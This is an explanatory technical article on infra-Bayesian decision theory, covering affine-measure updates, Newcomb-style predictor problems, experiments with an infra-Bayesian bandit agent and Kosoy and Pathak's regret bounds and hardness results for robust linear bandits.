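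The agent could avoid this problem by choosing a complete policy at the start and never reconsidering it, but it would then have to plan in advance for every possible history. Even a bird with three levers has quadrillions of possible histories. An update rule lets the agent work out its choices as they come up.

### Affine measures and the offset

Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution loses two pieces of information: how probable that distribution made the evidence, and what the agent would have received if the evidence had been different. Kosoy and Appel's theory keeps both. Its basic object is the affine measure, or a-measure, a pair $(\lambda\mu, c)$ made of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $c \ge 0$. It gives a payoff $f$ the value

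$$\lambda\,E_\mu[f] + c.$$

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of affine measures, and the lower expectation of a payoff is the smallest value that any member gives it. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the set must be normalised so that constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1 respectively. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. The full definition adds further pairs, some with negative parts, which simplify the mathematics without changing the minimum.

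Suppose the agent observes an event $L$, and let $g$ be the payoff it would have received if $L$ had not happened. The update replaces each affine measure by

$$(\lambda\mu,\;c)\;\longmapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu_L,\;\; c+\lambda\,E_\mu[\,g\,;\,\text{not } L\,]\big).$$

Here $\mu_L$ keeps the probabilities of the outcomes in $L$ and drops the rest, without rescaling. The added term is the part of the expected payoff that came from the dropped outcomes. A final step normalises the set by subtracting the same constant from every offset and multiplying everything by the same positive number.

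In the urn, both bets would have paid 1 on yellow. After the news, the distribution with probability $b$ for black becomes a measure with 1/3 on red, $b$ on black and an offset of $2/3-b$. The bets then have these values:

$$\text{black or yellow: } b+\big(\tfrac23-b\big)=\tfrac23,\qquad \text{red or yellow: } \tfrac13+\big(\tfrac23-b\big)=1-b\;\ge\;\tfrac13.$$

The lower expectations are still 2/3 and 1/3, so the agent keeps its bet. In this case, the set needs no further normalising.

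The same holds for any set of affine measures. After the update, the value of a payoff $f$ equals the old value of the plan that pays $f$ if $L$ happens and $g$ otherwise. The minimum over the set is therefore the old lower expectation of that plan. Normalising shifts and stretches all the values equally, so it cannot change which plan is best.

The drawback of this consistency is that the update depends on payoffs in a situation that the agent knows did not occur. If the choice had been between betting on red alone and on black alone, neither bet would have paid on yellow, and all the offsets would be zero. Before normalising, red would be worth 1/3 and black as little as 0, so the agent would choose red. It prefers black in one case and red in the other, although the urn and the news are the same. A Bayesian agent would not switch in this way, because its posterior does not depend on payoffs.

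The update can also depend on what the agent would have done. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments but assigns them no probabilities. The first gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second gives 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says, but after heads it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The table shows the lower expectation of each answer after the agent has seen heads, including the offset.

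| What the agent would have said on tails | Say "heads" now | Say "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

Saying "tails" on tails is the better policy, and an agent that follows it should also say "tails" on heads. An agent that would mistakenly say "heads" on tails should say "heads" on heads. If the agent updated the two environments separately, it would be indifferent in both cases.

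An agent that ignores the other possible outcome of the toss will have a lower guarantee, judged from the start, than it could have had. That is the reply to the fair objection that the best answer now should not depend on an outcome that didn't happen.

### Learning from a prior over sets

An agent with a single credal set may have nothing to learn, however much it observes. Infra-Bayesian agents learn because they have a prior over many sets. Each set describes some regularity in the world and leaves the rest unspecified. Kosoy's example in the Filan interview is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give those zeros probability 1. The other bits may follow any pattern, even one that no program can compute.

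A Bayesian agent can't leave the other bits unspecified, because averaging over the set produces one distribution with a definite forecast for every bit. Kosoy argues that Bayesian agents in effect start out certain that the world is simple enough for them to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes only that some properties of the world are that simple.

However, a Bayesian can sometimes learn part of a sequence it cannot describe. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that if every second bit is fixed, Solomonoff's predictor learns this, whatever the other bits are. If every second bit is only very likely to take a certain value, nobody knows whether the predictor learns the pattern. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it can represent the pattern directly as a hypothesis.

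With prior weights $w_i$ on infradistributions $\Psi_i$, the agent picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of lower expectations,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\underline{E}_{\Psi_i}[f].$$

It averages between hypotheses as a Bayesian would and assumes the worst within each one. When it observes $L$, it multiplies each weight by

$$\underline{E}_{\Psi_i}[\,1 \text{ on } L,\; g \text{ elsewhere}\,]-\underline{E}_{\Psi_i}[\,0 \text{ on } L,\; g \text{ elsewhere}\,]$$

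and rescales the weights to sum to one. If $\Psi_i$ is a single distribution, this difference is the ordinary probability of $L$, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, another puts it between 0.2 and 0.5, and they have equal weight. The coin lands heads. If tails would have paid the agent nothing, each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by its lowest chance of heads, 0.6 or 0.2, and after rescaling the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.75. If tails would have paid 1, the weights are multiplied by the highest chances, 0.9 and 0.5, and the first hypothesis rises only to about 0.64. Either way, the agent learns which range fits better, but it never settles on a single bias within the range.

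This kind of caution can protect an agent from an opponent who knows more than it does. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the predictor Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10, and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that the bet doesn't affect whether it is right expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega knows both answers and can predict the bets, so it asks a question that the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so it loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

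If an agent's credal set includes every way Omega might choose its question, every bet has a negative lower expectation, so the agent declines to bet. A Bayesian could also decline by considering the hypothesis that Omega anticipates its bets. Gelb objects that this Bayesian has to accept an odd causal story in which its bet influences the answer.

A class of such hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting has sublinear regret, compared with the highest lower expectation, under every hypothesis in the class. Matolcsi sets out what Kosoy has proved about this:

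- Any class of bandits with a credal set for each lever is learnable.
- A class of environments with finitely many hidden states is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever happens within the limits of the hypothesis.
- An infinite list of hypotheses is learnable if every finite part of it is.
- If a class is learnable, the best policy for any prior that gives every hypothesis in a countable class some weight will learn it.

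The proof for bandits uses an agent that pulls the lever with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often, without ever stopping. The lever with the best guarantee cannot keep averaging less than that guarantee, so the agent stays with another lever only while that lever averages at least as much. The condition about moving between states excludes traps such as the choice between heaven and hell. These theorems concern what an agent can learn from enough data, but finding the best policy for a given prior usually takes too much computation, as it does for a standard Bayesian.

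### Agents that face a predictor

Kosoy and Appel also wanted the theory to handle environments that depend on the agent's policy. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor called Omega lets the agent take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. Omega has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more. But if the prediction is correct, an agent that takes only the closed box gets $1 million, while an agent that takes both gets $1,000.

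A standard hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes how the environment responds to actions, so it cannot directly represent Omega's knowledge of the policy. Kosoy and Appel work around this by using two environments, one for each prediction Omega could have made. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the agent enters "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward.

| Agent's choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Lower expectation |
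|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the worst case is always one in which Omega predicts correctly, and the agent takes one box. The agent never sees evidence against this strange hypothesis, because Omega's predictions are never wrong. In a later version, an empty credal set replaces the infinite reward and marks the contradiction as impossible.

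In the Filan interview, Kosoy responds to the objection that whoever writes the hypothesis has put the answer in by hand, arguing that the agent can learn it. If the game repeats and the prior includes this hypothesis, the agent's reward converges to that of the best policy against a perfect predictor. That leaves the question of whether a prior usable in practice would include such hypotheses.

The method fails when the agent can never observe that a prediction was wrong. Suppose that the second box is transparent and that Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the other box. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, the box stays empty, and the agent never faces the full box that would test the prediction. The worst case is then an empty box whatever the agent would have done. Kosoy and Appel therefore restrict their claim to "pseudocausal"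 problems, in which nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. A small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction fixes the example, though Kosoy called adding such noise on purpose "a little hacky".

The offset matters in a related problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950. After heads, an agent that discards the tails branch sees only a $100 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the expected $500,000 from the tails branch as an offset and pays. Whether it should pay is as debatable as in the urn example, and here the agent hands over $100 knowing that it will get nothing back.

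### A working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) describes the first working agent built on the theory, a proof of concept. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so an action never changes the situation it faces next.

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many affine measures, but the agent stores only the corners of the set that can produce a minimum. This is enough because the lowest value always occurs at a corner, just as the lowest point of a polygon is at one of its corners. For the urn, the agent stores two corners, for $b=0$ and $b=2/3$. Updating is linear, so it sends straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. The agent therefore has to update only the corners it has stored.

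The agent can combine hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian does, or take their union without weights to express Knightian uncertainty. Storing a weighted combination as a single set can require a lot of memory and computation, because each corner of the new set combines one corner from every hypothesis. Twenty hypotheses with two corners each could produce about a million corners. Keeping the hypotheses separate and adding their weighted minimums would avoid this growth.

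Histories are cheap to store in a bandit. For each lever, the agent needs only the number of pulls and the number of rewards, since their order does not matter. In each round, it does three things:

1. It computes the lower expectation of every policy on a fixed list. A policy may choose between actions at random.
2. It selects the policy with the highest lower expectation and draws an action from it.
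3. It updates the stored affine measures on what it observes and normalises the set.

A short list of policies is enough for a single round of a bandit. In a problem with many steps, the list would have to include far more policies, and the agent would need to know its expected reward in every branch ruled out by an observation in order to calculate the offsets.

### Four experiments

Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian when it has no Knightian uncertainty. They gave it a single affine measure containing the same prior as a standard Bayesian agent, and ran both on four two-lever bandits. The two agents made identical choices when given matching random seeds.

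In the next test, the first lever gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change unpredictably every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 a round, compared with 0.3 for the first. Always pulling the second lever can fall short of the better lever by at most 0.3 a round on average, compared with 0.5 for always pulling the first.

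The Bayesian agents in this comparison had priors that put all their weight on one corner of the permitted range, and some of those corners favour the first lever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals do not determine, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse. The infra-Bayesian agent was designed not to learn. It would have stayed with the second lever even if the first had given higher rewards in every previous round, because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive.

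The third experiment was a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and $10 in the closed one if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor was right with probability $\alpha$. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p).$$

This rises with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls when $\alpha$ is below it. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, taking one box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also works in other problems with predictors, including some where the best policy is to choose at random.

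These results provide little evidence about Knightian uncertainty or the Nirvana construction. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how its predictions depend on the policy, so the agent had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. Any agent that maximises expected reward over policies would make the same choice with the same model. The experiment shows the advantage of evaluating whole policies instead of treating the prediction as fixed.

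The fourth experiment, the trap bandit, involved some learning. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. The world could be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better lever was also a trap that occasionally deducted 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever was better but had no probability for whether the world was risky. The researchers gave the Bayesian agents a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 that it was risky. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the lever with the higher expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling.

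| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 0.075 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 0.645 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
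| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.015 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. Under those assumptions, pulling the trap yields 9.6 points less on average than pulling the other lever. The regrets then imply that the typical infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trap only once, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times. In safe worlds, the worse lever yields 0.4 points less per round, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means that it chose that lever in 99 of the 100 rounds.

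The result therefore depends heavily on the prior the researchers chose for comparison. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the better lever has an expected reward of $0.7-10q$ for an agent that assigns probability $q$ to a risky world, which is below 0.3 whenever $q$ exceeds 0.04. A greedy Bayesian that started with even odds on a risky world would also have been cautious once it knew which lever was which. Judging by the medians, the Bayesian with the 0.01 prior does better overall than the infra-Bayesian agent if fewer than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. The advantage of the infra-Bayesian agent is that it doesn't require an estimate of that percentage.

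The agent's regret grows linearly in safe worlds, which Aryal and colleagues list among the limits of their work. They measure regret against someone who knows the true world. The agent does almost as well as possible by the theory's own standard, which is to maximize the lower expectation, because a risky world guarantees only 0.3 a round and the agent earns about that. It never discovers that a world is safe because it has no separate hypothesis for safe worlds, only a single set that includes both kinds. The other limits are the small number of hypotheses and the lack of states. The researchers have yet to extend the agent to decisions with several steps, continuous states or neural networks.

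### Pessimism and weak guarantees

Even when an infra-Bayesian agent does learn, its guarantee may permit obviously foolish behaviour. Matolcsi makes this criticism with examples of agents in environments that none of their hypotheses describes well. In a version of one example with simple numbers, the agent sees a bit each round and loses 3 points if the bit is 1, whatever it does. It can also touch a hot stove, which loses it 1 point and achieves nothing. The agent touches the stove as long as the bits alternate between 0 and 1, and stops for good once the pattern breaks.

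If the agent's hypotheses are bandits with credal sets, this policy has low regret under all of them. The hypotheses all make a long alternating run very unlikely, except those that allow any bit in any round. Under those, the worst case is an unbroken run of 1s, in which the agent loses 3 points a round. It loses only 2.5 points a round on an alternating sequence, even with the stove. The agent can therefore satisfy the regret bound without correcting the policy, and if the real world alternates, it will keep burning its hand forever.

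Whenever the environment is better than the worst case, the agent can lose the extra reward and still meet its guarantee. Matolcsi describes an agent that attributes everything it cannot explain to an evil deity. When something unexpectedly good happens, none of its hypotheses determines what it should do, and it may touch the stove even though it has already learned that the stove burns.

More detailed hypotheses help. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that every second bit is 0. The worst case without the stove is then a loss of 1.5 points a round, so a policy that loses 2.5 has a regret of 1 a round, and an agent with low regret cannot follow it. A hypothesis can help without describing the whole sequence. Suppose the bit is 1 only in rounds whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61 percent of them. No hypothesis with finitely many states generates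 this sequence, but a simple one fixes every fourth and every ninth bit at 0 and leaves the rest open. Under that hypothesis, the loss without the stove is at most 2 points a round, while touching the stove throughout this sequence would lose about 2.8, which is enough to rule out the policy.

Nobody knows how many such hypotheses an agent would need in the real world, or whether they would fit in its memory. Matolcsi considers one shortcut, a hypothesis that events unrelated to the stove cause at most a certain average loss. If the average is taken over a fixed number of rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of bad luck will eventually violate the hypothesis. If the average is taken over the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of that life testing the hypothesis, and the hypothesis class is no longer learnable. Matolcsi concludes that the guarantees proved so far are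 "pretty weak", though an improvement on those of classical learning theory.

Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. Its prior contains many hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on, say, the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly. If the prior contains enough such hypotheses, this answers the charge that the agent simply expects the worst. The agent in the trap bandit had no such hypothesis about whether its world was safe, and it stayed cautious for the whole run.

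The reply does not strengthen the guarantees. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy first argued that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, which it must do to learn. Matolcsi objected that the agent in the example already knows that the stove burns, and that a change in the weather should not remove its guarantee against a known danger. Kosoy granted that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but said that a natural learning algorithm would follow the best policy for some hypothesis that still looked plausible, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. She also proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent's behaviour should approach a policy that stays optimal when the environment contains a little noise. She soon withdrew it, because a broad hypothesis and a narrower one can both be true of the same world without any policy being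 optimal for both.

She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it is always conceivable that touching it helps. That would justify an occasional experiment, but the regret bound in Matolcsi's example allows the agent to touch the stove in every round.

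## Robust linear bandits and the boundary of efficient learning

The theorems about learning with credal sets put no limit on computing time, and Aryal and colleagues ran their agent only on problems with a handful of actions. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak proved that a learner can have low regret and run in polynomial time on one class of bandits with infinitely many levers, or arms. They also proved that no such learner exists for several slightly different classes unless NP problems are far easier than most computer scientists believe.

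### A credal set for every arm

In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. The learner knows the hypothesis class but not which hypothesis is true. In each round it picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution from that arm's credal set. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and calculates its reward from the outcome.

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. An ordinary bandit can't model this, because no arm has a fixed distribution of results. Standard methods for adversarial bandits need the reward to vary smoothly with the arm, but drivers may suddenly change their habits when a red light exceeds a certain length.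 In a robust bandit, the city learns the total number of trips and prepares for the worst way residents could divide them.

Exp3, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits, gives low regret in polynomial time when there are finitely many arms. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so it cannot handle a continuous range of timings.

In a smaller example, an arm is a number $x$ between −1 and 1, an outcome is a point $(u, s)$ in the unit disc, and the reward is $s$. Under the true hypothesis, $u$ has a mean of $0.4 + 0.4x$, and the adversary controls everything else. The mean outcome therefore lies on a vertical line across the disc, and the adversary does the most harm by putting it at the line's lower end, where $s = -\sqrt{1-u^2}$.

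| Arm $x$ | Mean of $u$ | Possible means of $s$ | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.92 to 0.92 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 |

The arm $x = 1$ gives the best guarantee, $V^* = -0.6$ a round. Under a different hypothesis, in which $u$ has a mean of $0.4 - 0.4x$, the best arm is $x = -1$. If the first hypothesis is true, a learner that always plays $x = -1$ can lose 0.4 a round compared with $V^*$.

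### Kosoy's 2024 regret bound

Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a large class of these problems. In this class, each hypothesis requires the mean outcome to satisfy linear equations whose coefficients can be any continuous functions of the arm.

Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially. Then it repeats this with the smaller set. This optimism is safe because the learner either earns about as much as the hypothesis guarantees or sees outcomes that contradict it.

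The bound depends on the constraints being equations. Kosoy shows that if each hypothesis instead restricts the mean outcome to one side of a plane, regret can grow almost in proportion to $T$ in high dimensions. With arms in an 11-dimensional space, it grows at least as fast as $T^{0.8}$. A hypothesis such as "the chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9" is an inequality, so the class excludes it.

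The thesis does not analyse computing time. To choose an arm, the learner has to find the most optimistic hypothesis in a set that may have a complicated shape, and Kosoy left open when a program could do this efficiently.

### Linear constraints that stay clear of tangency

Kosoy and Pathak study a narrower class. The arms form a ball, the outcomes form another ball, and the reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis requires the mean outcome $y$ of arm $x$ to satisfy

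$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

for some matrices $B$ and $C$ and a vector $d$. The disc example belongs to this class, since an interval is a one-dimensional ball.

A further condition prevents the constraints from being too close to tangent. In the disc, a vertical line at $u = 1$ would touch the edge at a single point, and near that position a small error in $u$ causes a large error in the guarantee. Moving the line from 0.99 to 1 changes the guaranteed reward by 0.14, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.81 changes it by only 0.014.

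The condition uses a constant $S$ between 0 and 1. For any point on the line but outside the disc, the distance to the disc must be at least $S$ times the distance to the part of the line inside the disc. The line at $u = 0.8$ meets this condition for $S$ up to 0.6, and a tangent fails it for every positive $S$. The regret bound grows as $S$ shrinks, and Kosoy's lower bounds show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

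### Learning in blocks

The learner combines each arm $x$ and mean outcome $y$ into one vector, $w = (1, x, y)$. The constraint is linear in $w$, so the permitted vectors lie in a subspace. In the disc example, $w = (1, x, u, s)$ has four coordinates and the subspace has three dimensions.

If the learner could observe mean outcomes exactly, each new one would either lie in the span of the earlier ones or reveal a new direction of the subspace. But the average of $n$ outcomes typically differs from the true mean by about $1/\sqrt n$. The learner therefore represents what it has learned by an ellipsoid, the set of vectors $w$ with

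$$p(w) = w^{\mathsf T} M^{-1} w \le 1.$$

At first, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$. The learner then works in blocks of $n$ rounds:

1. For each arm $x$, it treats an outcome $y$ as possible if $(1, x, y)$ lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no possible outcomes, it chooses that arm. Otherwise, it chooses the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
3. It plays the arm $n$ times and averages the outcomes. If the resulting vector $w$ lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds $ww^{\mathsf T}$ to $M$, which stretches the ellipsoid to include $w$.

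In the disc example, suppose the learner tries arm −1, then arm 1, and the adversary chooses the worst allowed outcome both times. Ignoring noise, the mean outcomes are (0, −1) and (0.8, −0.6). The ellipsoid now also contains vectors between these two, so the learner expects (0.4, −0.8) from arm 0. The −0.8 is optimistic, because that arm guarantees only −0.92. Arm 1 still looks best, so the learner keeps choosing it and has no further regret, even though it has learned only two of the three directions in the subspace.

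Now suppose the adversary at first gives the favorable outcome (0, 1) for the arm −1. The learner then prefers that arm and earns 1 per round for as long as this continues. If the adversary switches to an unfavorable outcome, the block's average falls outside the ellipsoid, and the learner takes the new outcome into account from the next block on.

An adversary can't surprise the learner in this way very often. Each update at least doubles the determinant of $M$, which increases the volume of the ellipsoid by at least 41 percent. Since the vectors have limited length, the ellipsoid can't keep growing at that rate, and the number of updates is at most

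$$q\,(4 + 2\log_2 n),$$

where $q$ is the number of coordinates of $w$. If the disc example runs for a billion rounds in blocks of a million, at most 175 of the 1,000 blocks can lead to an update.

A block that leads to an update may cost regret proportional to $n$. In every other full block, the average outcome was among those the learner had treated as possible, so the regret is at most about $1/\sqrt n$ a round. Leaving out constants, the total is about

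$$n\log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Short blocks make the second term large because their averages are noisy, while long blocks increase the regret from each surprise. The best block length is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### A penalised score and early stopping

The block method wastes rounds because the learner finishes each block even when the first few outcomes are already far outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which requires a way to score outcomes outside the ellipsoid.

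The new score of an arm considers every outcome in the ball, but adds a penalty to those that differ from what the learner has seen:

$$U(x) = \min_y \big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\, p(x,y)\,\big].$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is $p(w)$ for $w = (1,x,y)$, and $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt T$. The learner plays the arm with the highest score. After $n$ rounds with this arm, it calculates $p$ for the average outcome so far, and it ends the block once $n\,p \ge 1$. The block ends almost at once if $p$ is near 1, but runs for about 10,000 rounds if $p$ stays near 0.0001.

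To bound the regret, they first show that with high probability, no outcome's reward falls below the arm's true guarantee by more than $c\sqrt p$, where $c$ grows only logarithmically with $T$. For any $p$, the penalty $\lambda p$ makes up for this shortfall except for at most $c^2/4\lambda$. The highest score is therefore at least $V^* - c^2/4\lambda$. The score is a minimum over outcomes, so it can't exceed $r + \lambda p$ for the average outcome that the adversary actually produces. Combining the two inequalities gives

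$$V^* - r \le \lambda p + \frac{c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

Over a block of $n$ rounds, the first term contributes $\lambda n p$ to the regret, which is at most $4\lambda$ because the stopping rule keeps $np$ below 4. The second term adds about $1/\lambda$ per round. There are about $\log T$ blocks, because the learner weights each update by the length of the block and the determinant again at least doubles with each update. The total regret is therefore about $\lambda\log T + T/\lambda$, which is roughly $\sqrt T$ when $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt T$.

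No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, which earlier work showed require regret of order $\sqrt T$. In these bandits, the mean reward is an unknown linear function of the arm.

Kosoy and Pathak state that they proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with some help from GPT in finding relevant literature. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to $\sqrt T$. They also used several models to draft the detailed proofs in the appendix, revising the drafts over many iterations.

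The constants in the proof are large. In the disc example, the learner can never lose more than 0.4 per round compared with $V^*$, and the bound falls below this trivial limit only after roughly 20 trillion rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the paper includes no experiments that test this.

### Choosing an arm in polynomial time

Updating the ellipsoid takes only simple matrix arithmetic. Finding the arm with the highest score is difficult because each score is a minimum over outcomes and there are infinitely many arms to compare.

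Kosoy and Pathak use duality, which rewrites a minimum as a maximum over new variables. For example, with a single coordinate, $M = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for $w = 3$ is 9. This is also the largest value of $3z - z^2/4$, which occurs at $z = 6$. Applying the same idea to the whole score gives

$$U(x) = a^{\mathsf T}x + \max_{\|z\|\le 4\lambda}\Big[z_0 + z_X^{\mathsf T}x - \|b+z_D\| - \frac{z^{\mathsf T}Mz}{4\lambda}\Big].$$

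The vectors $a$ and $b$ are the coefficients of the arm and the outcome in the reward, and $z_0$, $z_X$ and $z_D$ are the parts of $z$ that correspond to the three parts of $w$. The learner can now maximise over $x$ and $z$ together.

The term $z_X^{\mathsf T}x$ multiplies two unknowns, so the problem may have several local maxima, and a hill-climbing method can stop at the wrong one. However, replacing the square root in $\|b+z_D\|$ with an extra variable gives a problem with a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have.

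*A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) shows how to solve such problems in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed and at least one of them confines the variables to an ellipsoid. The number must be fixed because minimising a quadratic function over a ball is NP-hard when any number of linear constraints can be added. Bienstock's algorithm searches for the best achievable value by repeatedly halving a range. At each step, it uses a method due to Alexander Barvinok to test whether a system of quadratic equations has an approximate solution.

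The answer may be off by a small $\varepsilon$, but the running time grows only with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The learner can therefore find an arm whose score is within $1/T$ of the best, which adds at most 1 to its total regret. The theorem does not specify the degree of the polynomial, so the method could still be slow in practice.

### Pitt's delaying trick

Pitt's delaying trick lets a slow learner count as fast by having it idle until enough rounds have passed that its long calculation is short by comparison. The trick is well known in the study of learning in the limit, where a learner sees more and more examples and must eventually settle on a correct description of their source. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) describes a learner that checks candidate programs against the data one at a time. If it runs out of time, it outputs the first candidate it hasn't yet rejected.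 Every step is fast and the learner is eventually right, but until then its answers may contradict data it already has. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) notes that such delaying tricks are available under every restriction on learners it considers. Eyraud, Heinz and Yoshinaka surveyed proposed definitions of efficiency in *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm* (2016). They wrote that how best to define efficiency within the framework was still an open problem, nearly fifty years after the framework appeared.

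Kosoy and Pathak's limit on regret, a polynomial in the problem's size times $T^{1-\alpha}$, rules out the trick. Suppose a problem of size $m$ needs a calculation of $2^m$ steps, the polynomial is $m^3$ and $\alpha$ is one half. For a problem of size 60, the limit after $2^{60}$ rounds is about $2.3 \times 10^{14}$. A learner that loses 0.4 a round while it waits will have lost about 2,000 times that limit. A larger polynomial or a smaller $\alpha$ would allow the delay at this size, but the loss would still exceed the limit at some larger size.

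### Changes that make planning hard

The efficient algorithm depends heavily on the shapes of the two sets and on the form of the constraints.

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Efficient learner |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Efficient learner (Exp3) |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | Planning is NP-hard |
| General polytope | Ball | Linear | Planning is NP-hard |
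| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | Planning is NP-hard |

If planning is hard in these problems, so is learning, because an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. Given a known hypothesis, you could run the learner on a simulated bandit whose adversary always chooses a worst permitted outcome. If the learner's average regret is small, most of the arms it plays must be nearly optimal, so an arm from a random round is probably a good plan. The strict definition of efficiency ensures that a polynomial number of simulated rounds is enough, whereas a learner that used the delaying trick might need exponentially many.

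**Outcomes in a simplex.** A simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex, so it is the natural shape when the learner can observe only finitely many outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak prove hardness using maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

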